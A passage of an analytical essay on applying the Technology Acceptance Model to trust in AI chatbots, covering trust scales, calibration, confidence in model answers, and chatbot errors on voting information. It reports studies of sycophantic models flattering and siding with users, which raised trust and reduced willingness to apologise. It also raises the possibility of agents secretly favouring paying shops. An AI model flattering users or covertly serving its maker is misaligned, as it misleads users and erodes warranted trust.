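Davis developed TAM for programs with fixed functions, which employees learned to operate and then used for a known job. People can use an AI chatbot for hundreds of tasks without learning any commands, and it can give different answers to the same question. TAM still predicts fairly well whether people say they will use a chatbot. It is less suited to explaining trust because its measure of ease leaves out much of the effort of using a chatbot. Its measure of usefulness also combines tasks that people trust chatbots with to very different degrees.

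### Ease scores near the top of the scale

Davis's business students had to learn how Chartmaster worked before they could draw a graph with it. Jiang and colleagues suggested that ease predicts trust less well than usefulness does because nearly everyone finds it easy to type a question into a chatbot. That would be a ceiling effect, in which ratings bunch near the top of the scale and vary too little to predict much. For example, if ease and trust correlate at 0.50 in a group with a wide range of ease ratings, halving the spread of those ratings would lower the correlation to about 0.28 if nothing else changed.

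Pitts and Motamedi interpret their result similarly, suggesting that once a conversation with a chatbot feels manageable, ease stops being a reason to use it and becomes a condition for finding out whether it is useful. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Upper Secondary Mathematics Education* (2025) describes another study in which ease had no significant effect on students' intention to use ChatGPT.

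The published scores give the ceiling explanation only limited support. The Edinburgh students surveyed by Bouyzourn and Birch gave ease of use an average of 4.0 out of 5, the highest of the seven qualities they rated. But expertise averaged nearly as high, at 3.8, and still predicted trust. A ceiling also shrinks correlations and standardized coefficients more than it shrinks coefficients in scale points. In Jiang and colleagues' survey of Chinese students, the coefficient for ease was small even in scale points.

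Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated it easier to use than the others did. Of the seven qualities, ease of use showed the clearest difference between the two groups. Practice may have made ChatGPT easier for frequent users, or students who found it awkward may have used it less.

Ease of use may matter more for some groups and some chatbots. *The collaboration code* (Lynch, 2026) cites a review of healthcare technology in which patients' use depended more on ease and professionals' use more on usefulness. The ceiling argument also applies poorly to chatbots such as Jordan's SanadJO, whose users choose services from numbered lists.

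### The effort of prompting and checking

Getting a good answer from a chatbot may be harder than asking the question. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) argues that writing effective prompts, revising the output and fitting it into one's work all take effort, and that many employees lack the skills. Davis's original items would capture some of this difficulty, since one of them concerned getting the program to do what one wants. An item such as "I find AI chatbots easy to communicate with" could miss it, because a student might find the conversation easy and still need six attempts to get a usable summary.

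Davis's idea of ease of use doesn't cover checking a chatbot's answers, so it would help to score the effort of operating, prompting and checking separately. Separate scores would also let researchers test Pitts and Motamedi's argument that trust makes a chatbot easier for people to use because they don't have to check its answers. If that is right, people who trust a chatbot more should report less effort in checking its answers but about the same effort in operating it.

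The effort of checking a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily discourage people from using it. Lynch summarises a survey about ChatGPT in academic settings, which found that the effort of taking precautions such as fact-checking did not reduce people's intention to use it.

Lynch's own study examined behaviour in millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude, grouped into 3,365 work tasks. Some users repeatedly corrected errors, for example by reporting that the code still didn't run. Tasks where this was more common tended to make up a larger share of all conversations (correlation 0.302). The correlation for requests to verify something was weaker, at 0.106. Lynch concludes that such precautions may help people keep using AI.

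These correlations are weak evidence, partly because of how Lynch handled missing records. Each conversation has one of five patterns, so if one pattern is more common in popular tasks, another should be less common. Yet all five correlated positively with use. This is possible only because many tasks have a zero for every pattern, and the five add up to an average of about 55% of a task's conversations rather than 100%. The correlations therefore partly reflect whether a task has records at all. The data also exclude people who stopped using Claude because checking it was too much work.

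Records of behaviour can also be ambiguous about ease of use. Lynch treats repeated refinement of an answer as a sign that people find Claude easy to use, but someone may ask for a fifth revision because they are struggling to get the answer they want.

### One usefulness score for many tasks

Chartmaster made charts, so an employee who called it useful meant that it was useful for making charts. Someone rating a chatbot's usefulness has to combine many tasks into one answer. One student might find it excellent for debugging and useless for finding references, while another finds it mediocre for both. Both could rate it 3 out of 5, although only the first has a strong reason to use it for either task.

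Bouyzourn and Birch measured trust, rather than usefulness, for 11 separate tasks as well as overall. These are seven of the tasks:

| Task | Average trust (1 to 5) | Correlation with overall trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Solving problems | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
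| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

Overall trust averaged about 3.2, higher than trust for any single task. Part of this gap may come from the answer options, which ran from "very low" to "very high" for overall trust and from "not at all" to "completely" for each task. The correlations are stronger evidence of a difference, because students' overall trust was almost unrelated to how much they trusted ChatGPT to summarise, even though summarising was one of the two most common uses. Explaining overall trust may therefore do little to predict whether a student will rely on a particular summary.

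Trust can also vary within a task. Tom trusted ChatGPT to debug his code but did not trust it to write more than 30 or 40 lines. Ella used it for summaries and first ideas but would "never trust it to like give me a finished product".

Ella was distinguishing between getting help with her work and handing it over. A general usefulness score combines the two. Both uses are common. Lynch cites an analysis in which 57% of conversations with Claude involved refining something together, learning or checking. In the other 43%, people handed Claude a task or had it fix errors.

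Having a chatbot write an essay probably requires more trust than asking it for an explanation. A student who asks for an explanation still has to write the essay herself, and may notice if part of the explanation makes no sense. If the chatbot writes the essay, she saves more time but depends on it more. Trust should therefore affect perceived usefulness more when people hand work over to the chatbot. A survey might find only a weak link between trust and perceived usefulness because many of the students in it mostly ask for explanations.

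Asking about specific tasks would solve much of this problem but would make the questionnaire longer. The Estonian survey did this with its passport and doctor stories, and found that usefulness was the stronger predictor of intention in one story and trust in the other.

### Honesty and goodwill in a program

Gefen, Karahanna and Straub thought that a technology could not have integrity or goodwill. Batya Friedman and colleagues had put the point more strongly in 2000, writing that "People trust people, not technology".

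McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, replied that people can depend on something that has no will of its own. For example, a pilot in poor visibility trusts the radar to prevent a collision. Even trust in a brain surgeon depends mainly on the surgeon's skill, since almost every surgeon means well. McKnight and colleagues therefore replaced competence with functionality, benevolence with helpfulness, and integrity with reliability. Later researchers applied these "system-like" beliefs to chatbots.

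The replacements suit a spreadsheet better than a chatbot. McKnight and colleagues used "helpfulness" to mean that a program had a good help function, such as a help menu, whereas a chatbot's helpfulness is almost the same as its usefulness. They used "reliability" to mean that the technology worked properly, without glitches or downtime, but a chatbot that is always available can still invent references.

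There is also reason to think that people apply human standards to chatbots. In experiments that Pitts and Motamedi describe, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers and responded well to their flattery, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011) proposed that human-like trust matters more when a technology seems more human. They compared Facebook, an online recommendation agent and Microsoft Access, a database program.

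*Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) found that trust had stronger effects when the type of trust measured suited the technology. But one of the technologies studied was Facebook, which seems human partly because people use it to talk to each other. Chatbot users aren't talking to a person, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

In the data for their 2025 article, Pitts and Motamedi had students rate chatbots on both kinds of quality. Averaging the four items for each gives these scores out of 5:

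| Human-like quality | Average | System-like counterpart | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3.6 | Functionality | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.3 | Helpfulness | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | Reliability | 3.1 |

On average, the students neither agreed nor disagreed that chatbots have integrity. A score of 3 could mean that a student was unsure or thought the question made no sense for a program. But reliability, which does apply to programs, scored almost as low, so the students' doubts may have been more about whether they could count on the answers than about whether a machine can be honest.

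Pitts and Motamedi propose a separate concept of "human-AI trust", which includes confidence that a system will act in line with the user's goals. This keeps part of the idea of goodwill without assuming that the chatbot has feelings or intentions. Surveys can test whether people's beliefs about a chatbot's goodwill predict what they do, though not whether the chatbot is capable of goodwill. So far the results are mixed, since human-like trust was the better predictor of only one of the four outcomes in this survey.

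### Trust scales for language models

Researchers have also developed trust scales for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) divided trust into closeness, which is emotional, and reliance, which is a judgement of competence. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2024, 521 of whom had used a language model.

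Among these users, closeness and reliance correlated at 0.94, so the scale barely separates them. De Duro and colleagues treat them as separate partly because reliance was related to cognitive flexibility and closeness wasn't, but the correlation between reliance and flexibility was only 0.07.

Some of the six items are also doubtful measures of trust. One is about spending a lot of time improving one's prompts. In TAM, that effort would suggest the chatbot was hard to use, but on this scale it raises the trust score. An item about whether language models work competently and without hallucinations (made-up answers) was left out of the final version because it fitted both halves of the scale. None of the remaining items is directly about errors.

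The items also suit non-users poorly. People who had never used a language model averaged 7.42; the lowest possible score was 6. Someone who has never written a prompt is unlikely to agree that they spend a lot of time on prompts, whether or not they distrust the technology.

In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues distinguish trust, the willingness to rely on a system, from perceived trustworthiness, a judgement of its qualities. Their scale has one item for each of eight qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. Answers from 752 British users formed a single factor with an alpha of 0.90. Ordinary users can't easily observe a model's robustness or accountability, so many may have applied one general impression to all eight.

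Other researchers can also lose the distinction between trust and trustworthiness when they use the scale. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a study of dependency on language models, measured trust with what appears to be the same scale, with items that begin "I trust my primary LLM will".

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale that Choung and colleagues developed for AI in general. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers combined them and kept competence separate. This suggests that people judge whether an AI system is well-meaning overall, but don't distinguish its kindness from its honesty. Even the combined version fitted the data imperfectly, with a root mean square error of approximation (a measure of misfit) of 0.106, when researchers usually want 0.08 or less.

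For research on TAM, any of these scales would also need evidence of discriminant validity from usefulness.

### Updates and agents

An office program in the 1980s stayed the same until someone installed a new version, but a company can change the model behind a chatbot without telling users. A student who spends a term learning that a chatbot is good at statistics may therefore have evidence about a version that no longer exists, even though her screen looks the same.

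Updates also make it harder for researchers to explain changes in trust. If trust falls between two waves of a survey, people may have learned more about the chatbot, or the chatbot may have become worse. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they record which version people used and when. The scales that refer to a person's main language model, or to language models in general, don't record this by themselves.

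If a chatbot can change at any time, users have more reason to care how its maker tests and announces changes. McKnight and colleagues call part of this "structural assurance", the belief that guarantees, contracts or support make success likely. Most TAM surveys of chatbots don't measure it.

Agents are a larger departure from office software. By 2026, people could use personal agents that sent email and bought things for them. Davis considered only systems that people operated directly, whereas an agent can act while its user is asleep. This affects every part of the model:

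- **Ease of use:** An agent needs little operating once it is running. Most of the effort is in setting limits and reviewing what it has done.
- **Usefulness:** A shopping agent can't buy anything for someone who won't give it a way to pay. Some trust therefore has to come before most of the usefulness, though a few small purchases could then build more trust.
- **Trust:** A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may send an email before she has seen it. A widely used definition of trust, which McKnight and colleagues quote, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it. This fits agents better than it fits chatbots that only answer questions.
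- **Use:** An agent that orders groceries every week is in use even if its owner never opens the app. Asking how often people use it would miss this. The permissions they grant, the spending limits they set and the share of actions they review would be better measures.

Honesty and goodwill also become more practical questions. An agent could favour a shop that pays the agent's maker, and the user might never find out. The user can worry about the company's motives without believing that the software has any.

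Surveys of people who ask chatbots questions can't test these arguments about what should change, because someone who trusts a chatbot to suggest a hotel may not trust it to book one.

### Rival models

In 2019, Dogan Gursoy and colleagues published an early alternative for customer service, the artificially intelligent device use acceptance (AIDUA) model. In this model, people first form an impression of the AI from other people's opinions and from how enjoyable and human it seems. They then weigh its performance against the effort of using it. This produces an emotional response, which leads them to accept the AI or object to it.

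AIDUA keeps close equivalents of usefulness and ease, so it extends TAM more than it replaces it. Its main advantage is that it treats objection as a separate outcome. A hotel guest with a complaint may insist on speaking to a person, while another guest has no need for the chatbot. Both would report a low intention to use it, so TAM would treat them alike.

Other models add perceived risk. In protection motivation theory, people's response to a threat depends on how likely and how serious they think the harm is, and whether they feel able to prevent it. In the survey of ChatGPT in academic settings that Lynch summarises, people who thought errors or misuse were likely had less intention to use it. Their intention did not differ significantly with how serious they thought the problems would be. These models are better suited to explaining why someone avoids a chatbot she considers useful.

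Perceived intelligence and expertise have mainly helped predict trust, as they did among the socially anxious students and those in Edinburgh. But trust usually includes a belief in competence, so some link is to be expected.

None of these additions does much to explain the gap between what people intend and what they do. In a survey of Dutch students by Athanasios Polyportis and Nikolaos Pahos, which Pitts and Motamedi cite, the link between students' intention to use ChatGPT and their use of it depended on their institution's policy.

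### How much TAM still explains

TAM is short, and researchers have used its constructs since 1989, which makes it possible to compare bank customers, physicians and students at all. It also predicts stated intention well. The correlations that Pitts and Motamedi published in 2026 make it possible to compare several sets of predictors in the same 229 students:

| Predictors | Variation in intention explained |
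|---|---|
| Usefulness alone | 64% |
| Usefulness and ease of use (TAM) | 65% |
| TAM and enjoyment | 68% |
| TAM, enjoyment, trust and subjective norms | 70% |
| Enjoyment, trust and subjective norms, without TAM | 63% |

The two beliefs in TAM explain nearly as much of the variance in intention as all five constructs together. Of the three added constructs, enjoyment adds the most, while trust and subjective norms together add only about two percentage points. For a quick forecast of intention, the extra items are hardly worth including, and even the ease-of-use items add very little.

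The last row weakens this defence. Three constructs from outside TAM predict intention almost as well as TAM does, so a high percentage doesn't show that usefulness and ease are the right beliefs to study. Almost any set of favourable opinions about chatbots might predict intention about as well.

Studies that use the same construct names are also harder to compare than they seem, because rewording the items for each setting can change what those items measure.

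## Is trust that comes from usefulness and ease well placed?

Acceptance studies usually treat more trust as a good result. Choudhury and Shamszare, for example, want chatbots to be easier to use partly because this should raise trust. But the surveys recorded what people believed about a chatbot without checking its answers, so they can't show whether the trust was deserved. In experiments that did check the answers, people were only slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and they trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them. Trust that comes from usefulness is most likely to be well placed when users soon find out about mistakes.

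### Calibrated trust

Researchers studied whether people's trust in autopilots and factory controls was well placed long before they asked the same about chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews many such cases and advises designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

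Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to over-reliance, where people act on answers they should have checked or rejected. Distrust tends to lead to under-reliance, where people reject or needlessly check answers that were good enough to use.

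A person can trust a system the right amount on average but too much or too little in particular cases, so Lee and See add two standards. Trust has good resolution if it differs a lot when ability differs a lot. It has high specificity if it depends on the function a person is using, or on the system's ability at that moment, rather than on the system as a whole.

In an invented example, a chatbot summarises articles correctly 95% of the time but finds correct sources only 70% of the time. Two users each ask it for 100 summaries and 100 sources. Both correctly expect it to be right 82.5% of the time overall, and both give it the same trust score. But the first user expects 82.5% accuracy on each task, while the second expects 95% on summaries and 70% on sources.

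Suppose an unnoticed error wastes an hour and a check always catches it. If a check takes 12 minutes, it is worth doing only when the chance of an error is above 20%. The first user expects errors 17.5% of the time and so checks nothing, while the second checks only the sources. If a check takes 6 minutes, the threshold falls to 10%, so the first user checks everything, while the second still checks only the sources.

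| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy of summaries (really 95%) | 82.5% | 95% |
| Expected accuracy of sources (really 70%) | 82.5% | 70% |
| Hours lost if a check takes 12 minutes | 35 | 25 |
| Hours lost if a check takes 6 minutes | 20 | 15 |

The first user relies too much on the sources when checks are slow and too little on the summaries when checks are quick, though her beliefs stay the same. A general trust scale can't distinguish her from the second user.

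The second user accepts five wrong summaries, but this is not over-reliance, because the user loses five hours to those errors and would have spent at least ten checking all 100 summaries.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Real users seem to be more like the first user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some people got multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others got trivia.

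The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, both users are perfectly calibrated on average, but the first would score 0.50 and the second about 0.72 (counting ties as half).

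Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the AUC for the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see. These are the results with ordinary explanations:

| Model | People's confidence | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

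The models' internal probabilities contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

People also overestimated how many of the multiple-choice answers were right. This is weaker evidence about everyday use because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and only about half of the answers were right. Anyone used to more accurate answers would have been overconfident on this set. The AUC is less open to this objection because it depends on how people ranked the answers, not on how many were wrong.

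A second round, with 179 of the 301 people, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the model had chosen each answer before writing the explanation, so the extra words could not make the answer more accurate. They didn't help people spot errors either, as the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was.

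This complicates the idea that trust should follow usefulness. A student may find a full explanation more useful than a bare answer, often rightly, because she can learn from it. If the explanation also makes her more confident in the answer, a survey will find that usefulness and trust rise together, whether or not the answer is correct.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident in a model's answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the analysis included only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether answers were right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So people can use a model's stated doubt when it is accurate.

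In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. These figures imply that people accepted about 86% of the model's right answers and 78% of its wrong ones.

It would be unfair to count all of the 78% as over-reliance, because most participants knew little about the subjects, and an answer with an even chance of being right beats a blind guess among four options. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the answer up. Current models also make fewer mistakes than the old ones used here, but those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to notice.

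### Chatbots that take the user's side

People may also trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. ("Sycophantic" here means agreeing with or flattering users too much.)

In the first two experiments, people imagined being in one of four conflicts posted to an online forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the article's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified in one version and unjustified in the other.

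The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after a chat with the flattering version. The scales all run up to 7.

| Rating after the live chat | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's honesty and morals | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
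| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |

The first four rows are close to the constructs in acceptance surveys, with response quality as a rough proxy for usefulness. One change in the chatbot's behaviour raised all four, so flattery could be a common cause that these surveys miss.

The imagined conflicts are better evidence on whether the extra trust was misplaced, because the flattering reply there contradicted the forum's readers. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, and the critical version disapproved regardless of what the person had done, so it may sometimes have deserved less trust. There was also no neutral version, so part of each difference could come from people rating a harsh chatbot lower. Cheng and colleagues explain this omission by saying that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

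The behaviour was also common in ordinary chatbots. In 2025 the team tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. People did not seem to notice the bias. Many who talked to the flattering version described it as "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical version.

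### Answers to voting questions

A voter registration deadline given by a chatbot is either right or wrong, whereas a quarrel between friends may have no correct verdict. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR story and its figures.

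In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface for developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and found similar results.

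Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. A voter who trusted all seven chatbots equally would trust some too much and others too little, even if her trust matched their average accuracy.

One answer gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who read it would have had a clear date within seconds. She could reasonably have called the chatbot useful and easy to use that day, and a survey would have counted her responses as support for the acceptance model. She would have learned of the mistake only when she tried to register.

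Appearance is also a poor guide to accuracy. In May 2026, Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on news topics. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain "buried factual errors", according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Some voters notice that easy answers aren't always accurate. One man who had used AI to research candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct." He could have settled many such doubts on an official website, but chatbots don't always send people there. States United, an American elections group, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI in late 2025 and early 2026. The answers directed voters to the state's official election site less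 than half the time. In a poll reported in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might, said they would use AI itself to check claims.

The voting test measured errors but not how voters responded to them, so it shows only that there was an opportunity for over-reliance. Evidence on health information suggests that people rarely check what chatbots tell them but are also hesitant to act on it. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice, both lower shares than for search engines and health websites. The survey did not cover how good the advice was, so it cannot show whether these people relied on chatbots too much or too little.

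Distrust can be misplaced too, since someone who avoids chatbots on principle and relies on a search engine may be no better informed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people gained about as much political knowledge from chatbots as from searching.

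### When experience corrects trust

Trust based on perceived usefulness may be reasonably well calibrated among regular users. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen it succeed and fail, so her opinion of its usefulness may be a fair summary of its quality. This could be true even if people misplace their trust in a 20-minute experiment with other people's questions.

There is good evidence for part of this. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers came to rely less on an advisor that had been wrong. Research on industrial automation gives similar results. Lee and See report that the loss of trust can be quite specific. When one automatic controller developed a fault, operators trusted it less but didn't lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

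People can learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot only if they find out quickly whether an answer was right, can check it without too much effort, and use a system whose performance stays about the same. Debugging code usually meets the first two conditions. Voter registration deadlines can be checked, but a voter asks about them perhaps once every two years, and the model may have changed in between. Advice about a quarrel often meets none of these conditions.

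Even when people can check a chatbot's answers, they may check too few to learn much about its accuracy. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a user checks three of its 30 answers, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34%. About a third of such users would therefore honestly report that they had found no errors, although about eight of the 27 answers they didn't check would be wrong.

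Both kinds of mistake can also be self-reinforcing. People who trust a system monitor it less, so they see fewer of its errors and trust it more. People who distrust a system stop using it, so they never see it improve. Lee and See report that people trusted automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it became more reliable. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 because they invented references may still judge them by those errors.

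Ease of use may win people's trust even though it is poor evidence that a chatbot's answers are right. Lee and See describe a survey of more than 1,400 people in which websites' credibility depended heavily on features such as a fast response, a postal address and photographs of the organisation. Such features often have no obvious connection with what a system can do. A chatbot that is easy to use may still help people calibrate their trust if it makes answers easier to check, for example by linking each claim to a source that supports it.

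### Does knowing more about language models help?

Teaching people how chatbots work is one possible remedy for misplaced trust. Among the Edinburgh students surveyed by Bouyzourn and Birch, those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less, averaging 3.06 out of 5 against 3.35 for the others. After controlling for familiarity and frequency of use, their odds of giving a higher trust rating were about 60% lower. The estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.044), and the students rated their own understanding.

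Lower trust isn't necessarily better placed. A student who knows that language models can invent facts may distrust everything the models produce, even on tasks they do well. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that technical expertise refines reliance, but they didn't test the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, so their data can't show whether the more knowledgeable students distrusted the inaccurate ones.

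In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. Familiarity with AI also gave no detectable protection against flattery.

More specific knowledge seems to work better. In one study that Lee and See describe, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft paths was only partly reliable divided their attention more appropriately between its predictions and the raw data. In another, training helped air traffic controllers whose decision aids were reliable only in some situations. Telling users that a chatbot is unreliable on local election deadlines would probably help more than telling them that it predicts the next word.

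People who are more inclined to trust automation can be better at noticing its failures. In a 1993 experiment, when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they present this as something to investigate.

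### Measuring reliance on right and wrong answers

Surveyors could make a start by replacing some of the agreement scales with a question about accuracy, such as "Out of 100 answers to questions like this, how many would be right?" They could ask it separately for each task and compare the replies with test results for the same chatbot. The average gap between expected and actual accuracy is

average gap = Σ (n / N) × |expected accuracy − actual accuracy|

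where *n* is the number of answers for one task and *N* is the total. In the invented example, the gap is 12.5 percentage points for the first user and zero for the second, even though their trust scores are the same.

This still measures belief. To measure reliance, researchers can show people real answers, some of them wrong, and record how often people accept each kind. An overall acceptance rate is not enough, because it doesn't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 82% agreement in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could have come from people who accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones, or from people who couldn't tell them apart at all. Participants accepted 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, which is much closer to not telling them apart.

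Several details affect how much such a test is worth:

- People should give their own answer first. Otherwise the researcher can't distinguish someone who relied on the chatbot from someone who already agreed with it.
- They should be able to check, at a realistic cost in time, and the researcher should record whether they do.
- The share of wrong answers should be close to what people meet in normal use, because someone who accepts most answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be behaving sensibly.
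- Errors should count according to the harm they could do, since a missed registration deadline matters more than a wrong trivia answer.

Designers can use the same two rates to compare versions of a chatbot. In this invented case, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and each version gives 1,000 answers:

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 720 of 900 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
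| Longer, more confident answers | 810 of 900 (90%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Doubtful answers marked as doubtful | 774 of 900 (86%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

If the designers measured only total acceptance, they would choose the second version, and users would probably also give it the highest trust score. With the third version, people accept 36 fewer right answers than with the second, but also 40 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade for questions about voting deadlines, but perhaps a poor one for film recommendations.

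Instead of measuring intention to use a chatbot, researchers who use acceptance models could measure how often people accept its right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If people who find the chatbot more useful accept more of its right answers and no more of its wrong ones, their trust is well placed. If they accept more of both, finding it useful may only make them less careful.
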